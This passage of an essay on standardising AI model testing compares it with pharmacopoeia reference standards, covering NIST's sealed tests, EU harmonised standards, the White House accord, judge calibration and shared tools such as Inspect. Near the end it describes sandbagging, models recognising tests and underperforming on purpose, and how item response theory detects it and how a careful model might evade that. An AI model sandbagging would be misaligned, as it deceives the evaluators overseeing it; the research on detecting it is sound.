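The comparison with general chapters is a little generous to these texts. Chapter 2.2.46, on chromatography, contains limits and becomes mandatory wherever a monograph refers to it. NIST AI 800-2 cannot become binding in this way, because AI testing has no equivalent of a monograph to refer to it. Chapter 5.27, on comparing alternative methods, is a closer match because it is for information only.

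The Network's members have not agreed on everything a monograph would need. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists points of agreement such as stating objectives in advance, reporting uncertainty and making results repeatable in principle. Its open questions include how flexible a report template should be and how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to models. NIST calls the agreement a "preliminary consensus" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

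Secrecy is another difficulty. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards. That is sensible, but it would prevent outside laboratories from repeating the tests where a wrong verdict would do the most harm.

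### Looking for a pass mark

None of these guides sets a score that a model must reach or stay below. The closest they come is the Network's advice to compare scores with a baseline, such as how well people do on the same tasks. This helps readers tell whether 10% is good or bad, but it does not define an acceptable score.

A benchmark made for a particular risk comes closer to a monograph. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark under a partnership with CAISSI (formerly CAISI). It is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). With a shared benchmark like this, every agency can use the same tasks, but agencies would still need to agree on the harness, the amount of elicitation, and the score at which to worry.

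The US government may already have a fuller method, but outsiders can't check. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) criticises the framework's secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date. The framework might contain pass marks, but a developer that disagreed with the government's result could not ask an independent laboratory to repeat an undisclosed test. Participation is also voluntary.

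### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is legally binding. It regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. It became law in 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Standalone high-risk systems, in categories such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028.

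The Act states its requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to write them, then publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for high-risk systems. The Commission announced its reference only on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026)). Under the old timetable, the duties for standalone systems would have begun two months before companies had any harmonised standard to follow.

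A quality management standard governs how a company organises its work, much as manufacturing rules govern a drug factory. An assessor can find that a company fails the standard, and that verdict has legal consequences. But the verdict concerns the company's procedures, so even if two assessors agreed on it, their agreement wouldn't show whether the company's model scores 62% or 71% on a test.

Harmonised standards also bind more loosely than monographs. A drug company needs the authority's agreement to use another method, and the official method still decides any dispute. An AI company can ignore a harmonised standard without asking anyone, as long as it shows in some other way that it complies with the Act. So even a harmonised standard with a detailed test and a limit would not automatically settle a dispute.

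Outsiders can see less of how these standards are developed than *Pharmeuropa* readers can see of how monographs are. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The code of practice

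The most capable models fall under a different part of the Act, the rules for general-purpose AI. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign.

The code comes closer than the harmonised standard to regulating tests of the model itself. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means the result must reflect the model and not a fault in the test, hold outside the test, and be repeatable by others.

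These are requirements for a good test, and many different tests could meet them. The two invented testers who got 62% and 71% for the same model could both publish all their settings, and anyone could then repeat either result. Both results would count as reproducible in this sense, but a threshold of 65% would still fall between them. The code can give the authorities grounds to reject a sloppy test, such as one in which agents could download the answers, but they would need more than that to overrule a careful developer with a different method.

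Other parts of the code also leave a good deal to interpretation, unlike a monograph's lower limit of 98.0%. In October 2026 the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, published a report on just one commitment, which covers who at a company is responsible for managing risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment's three measures and offers a detailed checklist for the first.

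### The White House accord

The United States has chosen promises over law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which Elon Musk signed for. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

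- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures will one day become law.

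Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in December each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

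The standards the auditors apply matter more than when they finish. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes their task as assessing whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. If each company writes its own minimum standards, as the word "internal" suggests, six auditors could approve six companies that would fail one another's rules. In medicine, this would be like auditing a factory against a specification that the manufacturer had written and no authority had approved. Such an audit can still uncover problems, such as a monitoring system that nobody had switched on, but it cannot show that two companies' models are equally safe. The companies could fix this by agreeing on common tests at their regular meetings, but nothing in the accord requires them to.

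### The case for fixing methods now

The strongest reason to fix methods is enforcement. Suppose a law required safeguards for any model scoring above 65%, and a developer reported 62% but the authority found 71%. Without an official method, the two sides would argue about elicitation, and both could bring respectable experts. The developer could also run several defensible set-ups and report the most convenient result, as the invented drug company did with its five assays. The Network's advice to document every setting makes such a choice visible afterwards, but nobody has the authority to say which setting was right.

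The other reason to fix a method is comparison. The Network wants its guidance to make results from different institutes more comparable, and its members have already saved time by agreeing on prompts beforehand. A fixed method also makes errors easier to trace, because it rules out most explanations for a disagreement other than error.

Those who would rather wait point to basic questions that remain open. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST blog post (Keller, Steed and Bergman), lists several, including how to tell whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, when to trust an AI judge, and how to compare the results of different tests. If an authority fixed a method before anyone had answered these, laboratories might agree closely on a number that meant little, as they did with the protein tests that counted melamine as protein.

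Industry groups have made a similar case. TechNet (2025), an association of technology company executives, welcomed NIST's plan because the framework would not mandate "prescriptive" methods. That preference is unsurprising, since TechNet's members would have had to follow those methods, but NIST had reached the same view in its own outline.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once most strong models score near the top, the scores no longer distinguish them, and models may have seen the questions in training. A raltegravir monograph can stay useful for many years because the molecule doesn't change, but an AI test fixed in 2024 would probably have been too easy by 2026. Binding texts can be revised, as the Pharmacopoeia's regularly are. The main difficulty is speed, because a revised monograph becomes binding only months after publication, and new AI models would probably have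 come out by then.

### What a fixed method would underestimate

The hardest objection to an official method is that its prompt may not suit every model. The Network writes that a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little" about what that model could do with a suitable one. If the official method had used the UK institute's plain prompt on SQuAD 2.0, every tester would have scored Llama 3.1 405B at about 73 and missed the 83 that the US institute got with better instructions.

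A fixed method with a plain prompt can justify a finding that a model is too capable to release without safeguards, but not a finding that it is safe. Suppose that SQuAD measured something dangerous and the limit were 80. A model that scored 85 with the plain prompt would be over the limit whatever a tailored prompt showed, provided the tester had ruled out leaked answers. A model that scored 73 might still exceed the limit with a tailored prompt. Regulators could therefore use the plain method as a quick first test and require tailored elicitation for every model that stays under the limit. The objection to a fixed method is weaker for ordinary quality claims, such as how well a model answers customers' questions, because the plain result may be the one that buyers need.

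The second stage would need rules as well, or developers would tailor less. An official method could set the amount of tuning effort and leave the choice of prompt to the tester. It might allow 40 hours of tuning on a separate set of tasks, require testers to use the best settings they found, and then count the average of four runs on the final set, all marked by the same judge. Skilled testers would still get higher scores than unskilled ones, so this would reduce disagreement but not end it. Chapter 2.2.46 similarly lets analysts adjust the printed conditions within limits, provided they show that the system still works.

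Marking is the easiest part to standardise first. The Network already holds that it should be the same for every model in a comparison, and a common marking rule doesn't disadvantage a model that needs an unusual prompt. The rule would have to be good, since even under an official one the expected answer can be "1628" when the right answer is $708. But when testers found such a fault, one correction would fix it for everyone, which isn't possible today because each tester picks its own judge.

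## What could serve AI testers as reference standards and shared tools?

Even if every AI tester followed the same written method, each would still need to check that its own software applied the method correctly. A drug laboratory checks its instrument by running official reference material through it before judging a sample. AI testers have no such material, but four things could do parts of that job: a frozen model, a sealed set of questions, a bank of answers that experts have already marked, and shared software with a common format for results.

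### A frozen model for checking the set-up

A reference model would have fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) that anyone could download. Each tester would run it first, with agreed settings, and test the new model only if the reference model's score fell within an agreed range. No testing body appears to have adopted one. But the 2024 joint exercise had the basic elements of this check, since three institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of 1,319 school mathematics questions.

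The range has to allow for chance. If the model has a 95% chance on each question, the standard error of its score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,319) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points

If the institutes had adopted an acceptable range of 94% to 97%, Singapore's first result of 89.9% would have fallen more than four points below it, and the testers would have looked for the parsing and token-limit faults before scoring any new model. The three final results (94.8%, 96.2% and 96.4%) all fall within the range. A good range is easy to set once the results are known, but a real one would have to come from a collaborative study done beforehand.

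The check catches large faults but often misses small ones. A sound set-up with a long-run score of 95.5% would fail only about once in a hundred runs, but one with a fault that lowered its score by one point would still pass about four times in five. Agent benchmarks are noisier. Unchanged reruns of LiveMCPBench had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the acceptable range for a single run would have to extend about 11 points either way. Averaging 16 runs would narrow that to about 2.7 points but cost 16 times as much.

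A frozen model is a better reference material than a powder in some ways. Every copy is identical, which a checksum can prove, and the stock never runs out. But the weights need software to run, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same weights can give different results through different providers or software versions. The leaflet for a reference model would therefore have to name the software as well.

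The official score can also be wrong, as can the assigned content of a reference standard. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford University project that publishes its results, and compared the scores question by question. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for Pythia, an older open model, contained empty answers, which scored zero. The rerun produced real answers, which scored low but above zero. If the official zeros had been the reference value, a working set-up would have failed the check and a broken one would have passed.

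A reference model also tests only the parts of the harness that it uses. A model that answered in one line, for example, would not expose the fault that ruined Qwen3.6's score, in which the software cut off output at the first line break. Testers would probably need one model that answers at once, one that reasons at length and one that uses tools. They would also have to replace these as models change, because a token limit that was ample for Llama in 2024 may cut off a newer model that writes ten times as much.

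### Why testers cannot divide by the reference score

In the assay formula, dividing the sample's signal by the standard's cancels the instrument's sensitivity, because the sensitivity multiplies both. One could try the same correction on AI test scores. Singapore's faulty set-up gave Llama 89.9% and the repaired one gave 96.2%, so the correction would multiply every score from the faulty set-up by 96.2 / 89.9, or 1.07.

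A model that answered briefly, lost nothing to the token limit and scored 97% would then get an impossible 103.8%. A model that reasoned longer than Llama might have lost 30 points to the limit and would regain about five. The limit's effect depends on how each model writes, so it doesn't act like a detector's sensitivity.

The same goes for differences that aren't faults. Batzner and colleagues compared two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. They tested two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Claude Code gave substantially higher accuracy than the other harness for one model and lower accuracy for the other. A correction based on one model's results would therefore move the other's score in the wrong direction.

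A reference model can serve as a system suitability test but not as an assay standard. Running ten reference models instead of one would at least show how much a harness's effect on scores varies between models. If the harness left some scores unchanged and lowered others by 12 points, the tester would know that any correction for an eleventh model could be off by about that much.

### Linking two tests through shared questions

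Educational testing has a better substitute for the ratio, called equating. Testing companies can't give the same college entrance questions every month, so they use many forms of a test, and some turn out easier than others. Equating adjusts the scores for that difference so that the forms are interchangeable. Kolen (2025) explains in *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* that when equating succeeds, candidates can expect the same score whichever form they take.

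One common design, which Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists among several, gives two different groups two different forms plus a set of shared questions, the anchor. Here is an invented version with AI models in place of students:

| | Old test | New test | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested last year | 62% | not taken | 70% |
| Models tested this year | not taken | 58% | 60% |

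This year's group did 10 points worse on the shared questions, so it is weaker, and it would presumably have averaged about 52% on the old test. It got 58% on the new one. The new test is therefore about six points easier, and a score of 71% on it corresponds to 65% on the old. (Real methods don't simply assume that a gap on the shared questions carries over one for one to the whole test.)

The reference models that check a harness could also link each new benchmark to the last. A frozen model can take two tests years apart without changing, whereas students learn and forget things in between. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has every model answer every question, which is rarely possible in human testing, so the models themselves provide the link and no shared questions are needed.

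Methods of this kind often rest on item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer to each question:

chance of a right answer = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c the chance of guessing right. For a question with four options, c is about 0.25. If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 62.5% of the time, and one that is a unit stronger gets it right about 80% of the time. Since ability and difficulty share one scale, a tester can add and drop questions without starting again. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) does this period by period. After screening the anchor questions, it looks for the adjustment that brings their curves closest to the original ones, and it gives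 more weight to questions with more answers behind them.

Equating isn't meant for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) says that no procedure, including item response theory, works adequately for such tests. A 2024 benchmark of school mathematics and a 2026 benchmark of day-long software projects, for example, differ markedly in content. Old reference models would also fail nearly every question on a much harder test, and scores of around 2% can't be used to measure how hard it is.

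The conversion should also be the same whichever group of test-takers supplies the data. New questions of a familiar kind may meet that condition, but a change of harness generally won't. Claude Code, for example, had opposite effects on two Claude models, which plainly violates the condition. Equating can therefore help when a benchmark needs replacing, but it can't settle the dispute between two testers who used different tools.

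Finally, the shared questions must be equally unfamiliar to both groups. If this year's models had seen them in training and scored 70% on them instead of 60%, the two groups would look equally able. The new test would then look four points harder than the old one instead of six points easier, and a score of 71% would convert to 75% instead of 65%. Screening can catch one question that has become suspiciously easy compared with the others, but it can't detect the problem this way if all of them have leaked.

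### A test that stays with its keeper

The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data their developers never see, and the testing period began in August (NIST, 2026).

Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and learn how leading models do on their own problem. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and scoring. Anyone who accepts the rules may apply to take part. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

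The programme began with three image tasks and one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. The scores below come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and lower is better in each row.

| Task | What the model must decide | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether a measurement image shows one of these tiny electron traps, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
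| Human genome | Whether software has correctly identified the genetic variants shown in an image | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public safety | Whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

The example model's genome result is poor, worse than the 0.5 that a program would score by giving the same answer every time. The score averages two error rates, and such a program would always make one kind of error and never the other.

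These tasks are far from the dangerous abilities that worry governments, and the programme is small. NIST plans four phases that would expand it to hundreds of tasks, but in the first phase it will accept only a very limited number of new tests and models. It also warns users not to expect similar results on new data.

The EDQM sends identical vials of a reference standard to thousands of laboratories, whereas with a sealed test, NIST keeps the material and tests the models itself. Using a single laboratory removes disagreement between laboratories, but it also means that no second laboratory can catch a mistake at NIST, and a tester elsewhere cannot use the material to check its own harness. NIST could give copies to other institutes, but each copy would add to the risk of a leak. If each of ten keepers had a 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly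 10%.

Secrecy also weakens with use, because each submission returns a score. A developer could submit 20 equally good versions of a model and advertise the best result, which would typically be almost two standard errors too high by luck alone. NIST's rule that it posts every submitted system's results with the submitter's name is a sensible answer, because readers can then see the other 19 results.

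### Publishing the method and hiding the questions

The Pharmacopoeia publishes its tests in full. That may help a fraudster, as with heparin, but it ordinarily does no harm, because publishing a test doesn't change what is in a tablet. When the questions in an AI test are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, even unintentionally, and the model may then score higher than it otherwise would.

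AITE splits the method in two. NIST publishes the task, the format and the scoring, and keeps the data. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), the specification for the video test, the data are 9,000 frames from scripted videos dating from April 2026, which human annotators watched and labelled. The scoring formula, in words, is

score = share of events missed + β × share of false alarms

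β = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p) / p

where p is how common events are. NIST sets p at 1% and the cost of a false alarm at 20 times the cost of a miss, so β is 20 × 99, or 1,980. With those weights, a single false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score. The example model's 0.069 would then mean that it raised no false alarms at all and missed about 7% of events.

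That may be right, but the weights look strange. They make a dispatcher's wasted glance at three pictures 20 times as bad as a missed emergency, and NIST may have swapped them by mistake. If the costs were reversed, β would be about 5. A model that missed 3% of events and raised false alarms in 1% of quiet scenes would score 19.8 under the printed weights and 0.08 under the reversed ones. An outsider can ask NIST about this because NIST published the formula.

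Outsiders can't question the hidden half in the same way. Experts were able to find wrong verdicts in published benchmarks because they could see the tasks. A secret answer key may contain just as many errors. Its keeper could let another institute's experts inspect it in confidence, or publish each batch of questions after retiring it, so that developers could at least check old verdicts.

The US government also hides the method behind its voluntary framework for testing models before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit. The usual argument for secrecy is that test questions must stay out of training data, which justifies hiding the questions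 but not a scoring rule or a pass mark.

Testing is harder when the developer also has something to keep secret. A company may refuse to let its weights leave its own computers, and the tester may refuse to send its questions there. In March 2026 CAISI, the US testing centre at NIST, signed a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to run a test while keeping the data, the model or the benchmark confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets an outsider run approved code on somebody else's data without receiving a copy. A tester might similarly be able to score a model without receiving a copy of it.

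The agreement covers research, not a working service. In the joint exercises, testers found faults by reading transcripts. Even if the research succeeds, a system that releases only the score would protect both sides' secrets but hide such faults, so someone both sides trust would have to be able to read the transcripts.

### Answers that experts have already marked

AI judges also need checking, and the natural reference is a bank of answers with expert verdicts. A tester first runs its judge on the bank and sees how often it agrees with the experts. No testing body appears to maintain such a bank for all testers to use, but whenever experts recheck a judge in a joint exercise or academic study, they create a small set of marked answers that could go into one.

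The bank should contain good and bad answers in known numbers, because the judge can err in two ways. Suppose that a bank has 200 answers that experts passed and 200 that they failed, and that the judge passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. If a new model's answers are really 60% good, the judge will pass 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20%, or 65%. The model reaches the 65% threshold because of the judge's leniency. But the tester can now undo the error:

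true pass rate = (observed pass rate − b) / (g − b)

Here g is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and b is the share of bad answers that it passes. The result is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 60%. This correction is the closest AI testing gets to the arithmetic of the assay, but it isn't very precise. With only 400 marked answers, uncertainty about g and b alone gives the corrected figure a standard error of about two percentage points.

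It also works only if the judge makes mistakes as often on the new model's answers as on those in the bank. Judges in the joint exercises did worse in some languages than in others, so a bank of English answers is weak evidence of how well a judge will grade answers in Telugu. A judge that catches older models' obvious mistakes may also miss a newer model's subtle ones. Like a reference standard, the bank would be valid for a stated use, and somebody would have to keep adding new answers.

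AI testers have reason to set up a reference standard soon, because the models they use as judges can be withdrawn. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks of how well models respond to people seeking mental health support. They could not fully reproduce one, MentalChat16K, because its judges were commercial models that had since been withdrawn. When they used newer models to judge the same answers, scores fell on nearly every measure. GPT-4.1 gave lower scores than GPT-4 Turbo had, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave lower scores than Gemini Pro. The drop was largest for qualities such as empathy and active listening, and smaller for safety.

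Without expert verdicts on the same answers, nobody can tell from that whether the old judges were too lenient or the new ones are too harsh. A tester who lacks such verdicts can still run the old and new judges side by side on a common set, but only while the old one is available, just as the WHO can calibrate a new batch only while it has some of the old. With an open-weight judge, the tester can keep a copy. In the same study, by contrast, rerunning another benchmark with its original GPT-4o judge and the original models gave almost identical marks.

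### Shared software and a common record

Shared software is the most developed of the four. In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for building and running AI model tests. It runs a test as a series of defined steps, scores the answers and keeps detailed logs. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists more than 240 contributors to the code and over 200 ready-made tests in a companion collection, Inspect Evals. The safety organisation Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. According to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal by the group that runs the collection, CAISI and the research institute RAND use it too. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has a similar open toolkit, Moonshot, which combines benchmarks with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour).

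These tools resemble CombiStats, the EDQM's program for biological tests, because testers who share them can rule out calculation differences when their results disagree. But Inspect lets testers choose the prompt, the limits and the judge, so two scores aren't comparable just because both testers used it. The ready-made tests also need checking, because any error that reviewers miss reaches every user. Volunteers write many of these tests by reimplementing benchmarks from published papers, working in teams for five weeks. A project manager and peer reviewers check their plans and code (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025)).

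Two runs of the same test procedure can still produce results that can't be compared. In the HELM reruns, Batzner and colleagues had to leave one benchmark uncompared because the official and local runs had drawn different examples from the same dataset. The underlying software had changed the order of the rows.

Every Eval Ever, the project that Batzner and colleagues describe, is a standard form for recording test results, with a public database behind it. It launched in February 2026 and is meant to make the differences between harnesses visible without removing them. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, and it can include every individual answer. Converters fill in the form automatically from Inspect, HELM and another popular harness. The database holds about 230,000 results, according to IBM Research's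 *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

One entry shows why the settings matter. Different testers have reported 63.7% and 48.8% for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the general knowledge test MMLU, and it took a long investigation to trace the gap to their harnesses. The database keeps both figures and records where each came from. Contributors can't quietly overwrite a record, and they correct errors by adding a note.

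Inconsistent units also cause trouble in AI testing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers use it to check how much compression has degraded a model. The calculation divides the model's total error by the length of the text, which some software counts in tokens and some in words. The same run of Llama-2-7B gives 5.47 when the length is counted in tokens and 8.79 when it is counted in words. Both numbers are called perplexity, but the second is 61% higher, a far wider gap than the one between the two heparin units.

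The form can't record what testers don't disclose. For 98% of its results, the database has no information on the platform that ran the model. Contributors give the randomness setting 23% of the time, averaged over the 31 formats the database draws on. The project accepts incomplete records on purpose, because a strict form would have shut out most existing results. The Pharmacopoeia, by contrast, does not accept a result without a valid suitability test. The project is already useful for finding out why two scores differ, and UK AISI has begun to work with it on making results reproducible (Ghosh (2026), in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*).

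### How AI references wear out

Benchmarks become outdated much faster than the EDQM's reference standards. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists 14 tests as "legacy" on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. They include MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, published in January 2025 as a test for experts. The company now uses newer or harder versions of several of them.

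Item response theory can give some warning that a benchmark is close to saturation, when most strong models score near the top. Batzner and colleagues estimated the difficulty of individual questions and found a narrower range in GPQA than in Wordle Arena, a word-puzzle benchmark. They inferred that GPQA might go quickly from hard to saturated.

Equating lets testers replace a worn-out benchmark and keep the same scoring scale, provided they do it in small steps. Small errors in each step can add up, though, as they do when the WHO replaces a biological standard.

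Test questions leak more slowly when testers use fewer at a time. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score at 1% to 3% of the cost. A tester who asks ten questions also exposes only those ten instead of hundreds. But the most informative questions would be asked most often, so they would leak first.

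The same study deals with a problem that has no counterpart in chemistry. Some models may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise a test from its style. Item response theory can help detect it. A weak model should fail the hard questions first, so one that fails easy questions while solving hard ones looks suspicious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could detect naive sandbagging this way, and could also detect when somebody had swapped the model behind an online service. A model that deliberately failed the same questions a weaker model would fail would presumably be much harder to catch.

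## Who could maintain shared AI test methods and reference tools?

A frozen reference model, a sealed test set and a bank of marked answers would each need somebody to look after them for years. The EDQM's work shows what that involves. A maintainer of AI tests would have to:

- decide on the written methods, by a procedure that even the losing side accepts
- keep the reference materials and replace them in time, which for AI mostly means writing new questions before the old ones leak
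- run studies in which several testers try the same thing, to set official values and acceptable ranges
- answer users' questions and warn them about faults
- withdraw whatever has become obsolete
- stay solvent without depending too heavily on the companies it tests or on any one government

Several bodies already do two or three of these jobs for AI. None does all six.

### NIST and its testing centre

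NIST has the most relevant experience with materials. It has sold reference materials to laboratories for more than a century, and it now keeps sealed tests for AI models. For the 2026 financial year Congress gave it $1.85 billion, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement and up to $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks US spending bills. The $55 million is not far below what the whole EDQM spent in 2022. But Congress decides the funding each year, and for 2026 it had to reject the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

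CAISI's partnerships, which NIST (2026) listed in a March presentation, would also help a maintainer. Agreements with leading developers give the centre access to models before and after release, and let it try to break the models' safeguards without violating the terms of service. Agreements with testers such as METR, Scale AI and RAND give it access to private benchmarks and let it share versions it has improved. CAISI could therefore fix a faulty marking rule in one of these benchmarks and pass on the corrected version. More than 290 organisations have joined NIST's AI consortium.

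The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much less independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited those two to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

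In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, but they point the same way. (NIST itself still publishes drafts, such as the one on uplift studies.)

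A political office that helps run the testing centre could delay an awkward result, and outsiders might never know if the centre no longer publishes its work. Health ministers don't have that much influence over the European Pharmacopoeia's monographs.

Congress may write the centre into law. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would do so and authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not necessarily limit the White House's influence over it.

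The centre's mandate is a problem for foreign users even if nobody interferes. NIST's presentation lists five priorities for CAISI, including tracking competition with China and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. The Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of NIST's other AI work, aims to position the United States to "dominate in the AI technical standards arena". These are ordinary aims for a national agency, but a French or Chinese developer that scored badly on an American test would have a reason to distrust the test, even if it was sound.

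### The International Network

The International Network is the only candidate whose main activity is comparing testers' results. It has run three joint exercises and written a guide for third-party evaluators. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

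Maintaining shared methods and tools takes much more work than coordinating institutes. The Network appears to have no laboratory or budget of its own, so it can do only what its members' staff have time for. If it adopted a reference model, one institute would have to store the files, check that the model still got the official score when run on new software, and answer emails from testers who got the wrong score. The UK institute is the obvious candidate because it already maintains Inspect, the shared testing toolkit. The other institutes would then depend on the British government to keep funding the work.

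At its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, members planned further guidance, especially on agents, according to AISI. The French institute published advice there on testing with limited resources. It recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform, asking which results would change that decision, and running a light test first to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. A maintainer with little money could use the same approach to set priorities. It would choose a reference model that lets testers find a broken harness in an hour over a large benchmark that no authority uses.

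### The European Commission and Article 84

EU law comes closer to requiring a maintainer. *Article 84* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". The structure must give independent technical or scientific advice to the Commission, authorities that police the market and the board of national representatives that oversees the Act. It must also do the work that a 2019 regulation assigns to EU testing facilities for ordinary products. That includes testing products when authorities ask and developing new methods of analysis, which is a large part of what the EDQM's laboratory does.

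Article 84 applies from 2 August 2026, according to an online edition of the Act (*Article 84*). The Commission does not appear to have designated a structure by early December. The Act's preamble gives the structure the modest purpose of supporting enforcement and making testing capacity available to member states (*Recital 152*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Article 84 does not require the structure to publish an official method or distribute reference material, though developing new methods could lead to that.

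The Commission's Joint Research Centre would be a natural choice. It already produces reference materials for laboratories that test food and the environment, and it has studied how existing technical standards fit the AI Act. The Commission can also answer users' questions through the AI Act Service Desk, whose website, according to a Council of the EU document, collects guidelines, harmonised standards and the contact points of national authorities.

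If the Joint Research Centre wrote the official test, the Commission would both set the test and punish developers who failed it, because its AI Office enforces the Act's rules for the most capable models. The EDQM writes tests but can't fine anybody, so it has less to gain from a particular result. The Commission could reduce the problem by letting outside experts and national institutes approve the methods. Countries outside the EU would still have no vote, which matters because most of the leading developers are American.

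### Standards committees and non-profits

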